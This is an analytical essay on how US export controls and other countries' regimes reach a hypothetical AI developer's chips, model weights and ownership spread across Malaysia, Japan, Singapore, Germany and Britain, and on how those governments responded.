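Each of the five governments has power over what is inside its borders. Malaysia can inspect its data center or cut off the electricity, but the developer could continue more slowly with the 400 chips in Japan. A German court can order the seizure of the server, but each of the two training sites also has a full copy of the weights if the developer used DiLoCo. Britain and Singapore are better placed because the people who run the developer and the cloud company are there. A British court can order the developer to hand over files it controls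 abroad, and Singapore can order the cloud company to end the contract at both sites. Either would first need a law that gives it grounds for the order.

The United States has none of these pieces on its territory, yet its export rules reach most of them.

| Piece | Government on the spot | Reach of US export law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | United Kingdom | Headquarters: a restricted company if its ultimate parent is in China |
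| 600 chips | Malaysia | Origin of the technology, plus a license requirement for the location |
| 400 chips | Japan | Origin of the technology; a license only for certain customers or uses |
| Owner of the chips | Singapore | Possession: it must follow US rules for the chips it holds |
| Weights | Germany | Usually none |

### How US rules reach abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, the chips are subject to US law wherever they are. Whether anyone needs a license depends on where the chips go, who gets them and how they will be used. The rules apply to whoever holds the chips, so the Singapore company has to follow them even if it bought its chips secondhand in Japan.

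Now suppose the developer's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The developer has 9.5 million TPP in Malaysia and 6.3 million in Japan, each below the limit of 12 million. If the cloud company moves work between the two sites, the sites probably count as linked, and their total of 15.8 million requires a license. If the developer's owners were all British, the same machines could do the same work without that license. The headquarters test also covers restricted countries other than China, and Katten lists Belarus, Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua among them.

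BIS has little power over the weights now that it has removed ECCN 4E091 and the related rule on weights trained abroad, as Holland & Knight note. It could recover some of this power by attaching conditions on weights to a chip license, as it did for H200 sales to China. If an American company runs the German server, the 2018 CLOUD Act lets US investigators demand data that the company controls abroad. That law helps investigators get evidence but doesn't restrict where the developer sends its model.

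American officials need the Malaysian government's consent to enter a building in Malaysia, even if the US has a legal claim over the chips inside. BIS therefore relies mainly on its power over future supply. It can refuse licenses for the next shipment or put a company on the Entity List. In the 2026 remote access rule, BIS also warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

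### Licenses that depend on the country

A supplier needs a license for the 600 chips in Malaysia even if every customer there is Malaysian, because the 2026 rule requires one for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS decides case by case. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with the agency on enforcement. A company's application may therefore suffer because of its government's actions or inaction.

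The review is stricter than it is for some countries that already needed licenses. A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for two older groups of countries, one of which includes Kazakhstan, but an application for Singapore gets no such presumption. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that BIS chose the four Southeast Asian countries because they were hubs for moving chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. He was less sure about Brazil, but mentioned its weaker rules on disclosing who operates a company. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

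Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the country license, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. If an American cloud company owned the Singapore one, the 600 chips could go to Malaysia under this exception. The exception depends on who receives the chips, so the British developer could still rent them. The exception doesn't override other controls, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress, so the American company would still need a license to give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP.

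The exception is practical because US authorities can easily investigate and fine an American parent company. But it also gives American companies an advantage over local rivals. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market in which Singaporean operators face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. That advantage may not last, because President Trump has recently commented on restricting American companies' data centers abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although it is unclear what policy might follow.

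The United Arab Emirates has separate terms under a July 2026 rule titled "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". Suppliers need a license for advanced chips unless everyone in the transaction is on a list of preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. License applications for other transactions get a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman. If the 600 chips were in Abu Dhabi and the local operator was preapproved, the supplier would still need a license unless any Singapore company in the transaction was also preapproved. Projects with many owners are therefore less likely to qualify for the exception than those with one, but they still face an easier review than in Malaysia.

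### The suspended rule on affiliates

Ownership also matters when it traces back to a company on the Entity List. Traditionally, BIS did not extend a listing to separate subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended listings to any non-US company in which listed companies own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that their stakes are added together, so two listed owners with 30 and 20 percent are enough. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule, even if a listed company chooses most of the directors.

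The headquarters test already covers advanced chips for Chinese groups. The Affiliates Rule would also cover affiliates of listed companies based elsewhere. Suppose two listed Malaysian companies own 30 and 20 percent of the Singapore cloud company. Its chip purchases for the Japanese site need no country license, and it has no parent in an arms-embargoed country. But under the Affiliates Rule, BIS would treat it like its listed owners, and suppliers would generally need a license to sell it those chips and many ordinary US goods.

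BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and the suspension now runs through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in return for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) attributes the new end date to the two countries' extension of their trade truce in September 2026. BIS can reinstate the rule without further notice, and exporters must still follow existing guidance on customers with listed owners.

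BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the rule for one year would spare companies only 245 license applications. That number understates the rule's effect. No government list would name every company the rule covers, so exporters would have to investigate the owners of many customers that it doesn't cover.

### What other export regimes cover

The governments in the example have export controls too, but these say little about rented computing or weights.

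| Regime | Rented computing | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No entry | No entry |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | At most as technical assistance for weapons or certain military uses | No specific entry; general rules for sensitive uses |
| United Kingdom | Much the same as the EU | Much the same as the EU |
| Japan | No specific control | No specific entry; rules on technology transfer may apply |
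| China | The law can cover services | Possibly, if they contain a restricted technology |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 countries that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items, but each member issues its own licenses. Britain, Germany and Japan belong to it, while Singapore, Malaysia and China do not. The lists cover powerful computers, using an older measure based on high-precision arithmetic, so some AI servers may need a license. All members, including Russia, must agree to any change.

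The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation counts it as an export to send software or technology out of the EU electronically, or to make it available online to someone outside the EU. If the developer downloads its weights from Germany to Britain, the transfer could be an export from the EU. It would normally need no license because the EU's control list has no entry for weights. It could still need one if the weights were for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo.

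The regulation's definition of technical assistance is broad enough that a lawyer could argue it includes renting out a controlled server. But the service would have to relate to a listed item, and the license requirement applies only to the same sensitive uses. An ordinary training run for a Chinese company would probably not need a license. The EU can restrict computing services directly through sanctions, as it did in October 2025 for AI and high-performance computing services to Russia.

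British law is similar because it grew out of the EU's rules. In 2022 Britain added China to the countries for which exports of unlisted items to military users can require a license. Official guidance on technology in the cloud is based on the locations of the sender and intended recipient, so storing the weights in Germany would matter less than who is meant to receive them. Japan likewise doesn't require a license when a company stores its own technology on a foreign server solely for its own use. These rules spare companies unnecessary license applications, but they leave the German server's security to other laws.

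China's 2020 Export Control Law covers services as well as goods and technology, so China wouldn't face the doubts that BIS does about its authority over services. In 2020 Beijing also added some recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted technologies. The Shanghai parent might need a Chinese license to send its British subsidiary a trained model that uses such an algorithm. Chinese law can also work against American controls. Since 2021 the government has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers unjustified, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply anyway. A Singaporean provider with business in China could thus face a US penalty if it serves a customer and a Chinese lawsuit if it drops that customer.

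### How Malaysia, Singapore and China responded

Malaysia chose to cooperate with the US rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data center operators should comply. Operators that want more American chips can hardly ignore the rule. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, Johari said he would notify every approved project once Washington officially explained the requirements. He had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, and he asked the United States to tell Malaysia which companies planned to bring chips in.

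The Straits Times reported that Malaysia also added its own requirements in July 2026 for exporting US-made AI chips or moving them through the country. Those rules govern where chips go, but not who rents them. The government has also promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies that Washington has blacklisted, according to the newspaper's *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Washington had described three of those companies as Malaysian, but Malaysia says only two are, and the list can't work well while the two governments disagree about a company's nationality.

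Singapore was more reserved. Its ministries said they were studying the rule and looking for ways to keep "trusted access" for Singaporean companies (The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). They also said Singapore did not condone companies using their links to the country to break other countries' laws. This is not a promise to enforce American rules. Singapore's police investigate violations of Singaporean law, such as false declarations about where a server is going.

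Fedasiuk argued that Beijing has a reason to avoid a strong reaction. China denies that its developers depend on smuggled chips or foreign computing, so retaliating against a rule that blocks both would undercut that denial. But this is an American analyst's reasoning, and China's recent actions suggest otherwise. Soon after the Affiliates Rule came out in 2025, China announced rare earth controls that also covered some products made abroad, in part because they contained small amounts of Chinese material. The truce that suspended both measures expires on January 10, 2027, five weeks before the deadline for existing data centers to get a US license. China could therefore respond to the remote access rule in the trade talks without passing a new law.

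### Acting alone or together

The United States can act quickly on its own. The remote access rule took effect three days after BIS released it, whereas a new Wassenaar entry needs the consent of 42 governments. Advanced chips depend so heavily on American technology that a refusal by Washington has consequences almost everywhere. Waiting for other governments to agree would give restricted companies time to buy or rent more chips.

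A government that acts alone can also make later joint controls more likely. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important machines, followed with their own restrictions in 2023. The case-by-case review for the five new countries may have a similar effect, because it rewards governments that work with BIS.

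But controlling the chip supply doesn't give Washington all the information it needs. In the example, American sellers know how many chips they shipped, Malaysia and Japan can check which chips are still there, and Britain's company register may help trace the developer to its Shanghai parent. Someone has to combine these records to establish that a restricted company has 15.8 million TPP.

Cooperation between governments can go badly. Singapore and the United States examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting chips to China, for months without sharing what each knew. Singapore began investigating in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore then sought help with Megaspeed's declarations about where servers had gone, but the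 American server maker Supermicro provided very little information, said Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister. The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that US law enforcement had done little despite repeated requests. Teo acknowledged that such agencies may have reasons to withhold information.

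A joint arrangement could start with a small exchange of records. The United States could send Malaysia the serial numbers and buyers of licensed chips, as Johari in effect requested, and Malaysia could report which chips its inspectors found. This would require far less agreement than a treaty that registers almost every cluster. But a leak could expose commercial secrets or warn a suspect, and officials might use the records to help a local company compete, so the arrangement would need limits on who can see the records and for what purpose.

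Governments are also more likely to support joint rules that they helped write. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline, even under contracts they had already signed. Britain and France directed companies to fulfill their contracts, and Washington withdrew the measures within five months. Governments that help write a rule may insist on weaker limits, however, and a restricted company can still look for a country outside the agreement.

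### Will buyers turn to other suppliers?

Critics of broad US controls argue that foreign customers will avoid American products if Washington can change the terms after a sale. Something like this happened after 1999, when the United States moved commercial satellites onto its list of military goods and made licenses much harder to get. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts and that Chinese rockets could launch. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed about 14 years later. How much business American companies lost because of the controls is still disputed.

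AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, most of which European companies could make. Few companies anywhere can make an advanced accelerator, and most of those rely on American technology. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, a Chinese alternative, could violate US export rules because Huawei had probably obtained them through earlier violations. A Malaysian operator that switched to Huawei could therefore still face US enforcement.

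In the short term, customers are more likely to move from Asian cloud companies to American ones, which can get the same chips with less delay. That doesn't hurt NVIDIA much, but it gives governments in the region a reason to want suppliers they can rely on. The bank CIMB estimated that the US rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, with data center operations disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed. That loss would be manageable for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Individual data center companies, which decide whose chips to buy, could lose much more.
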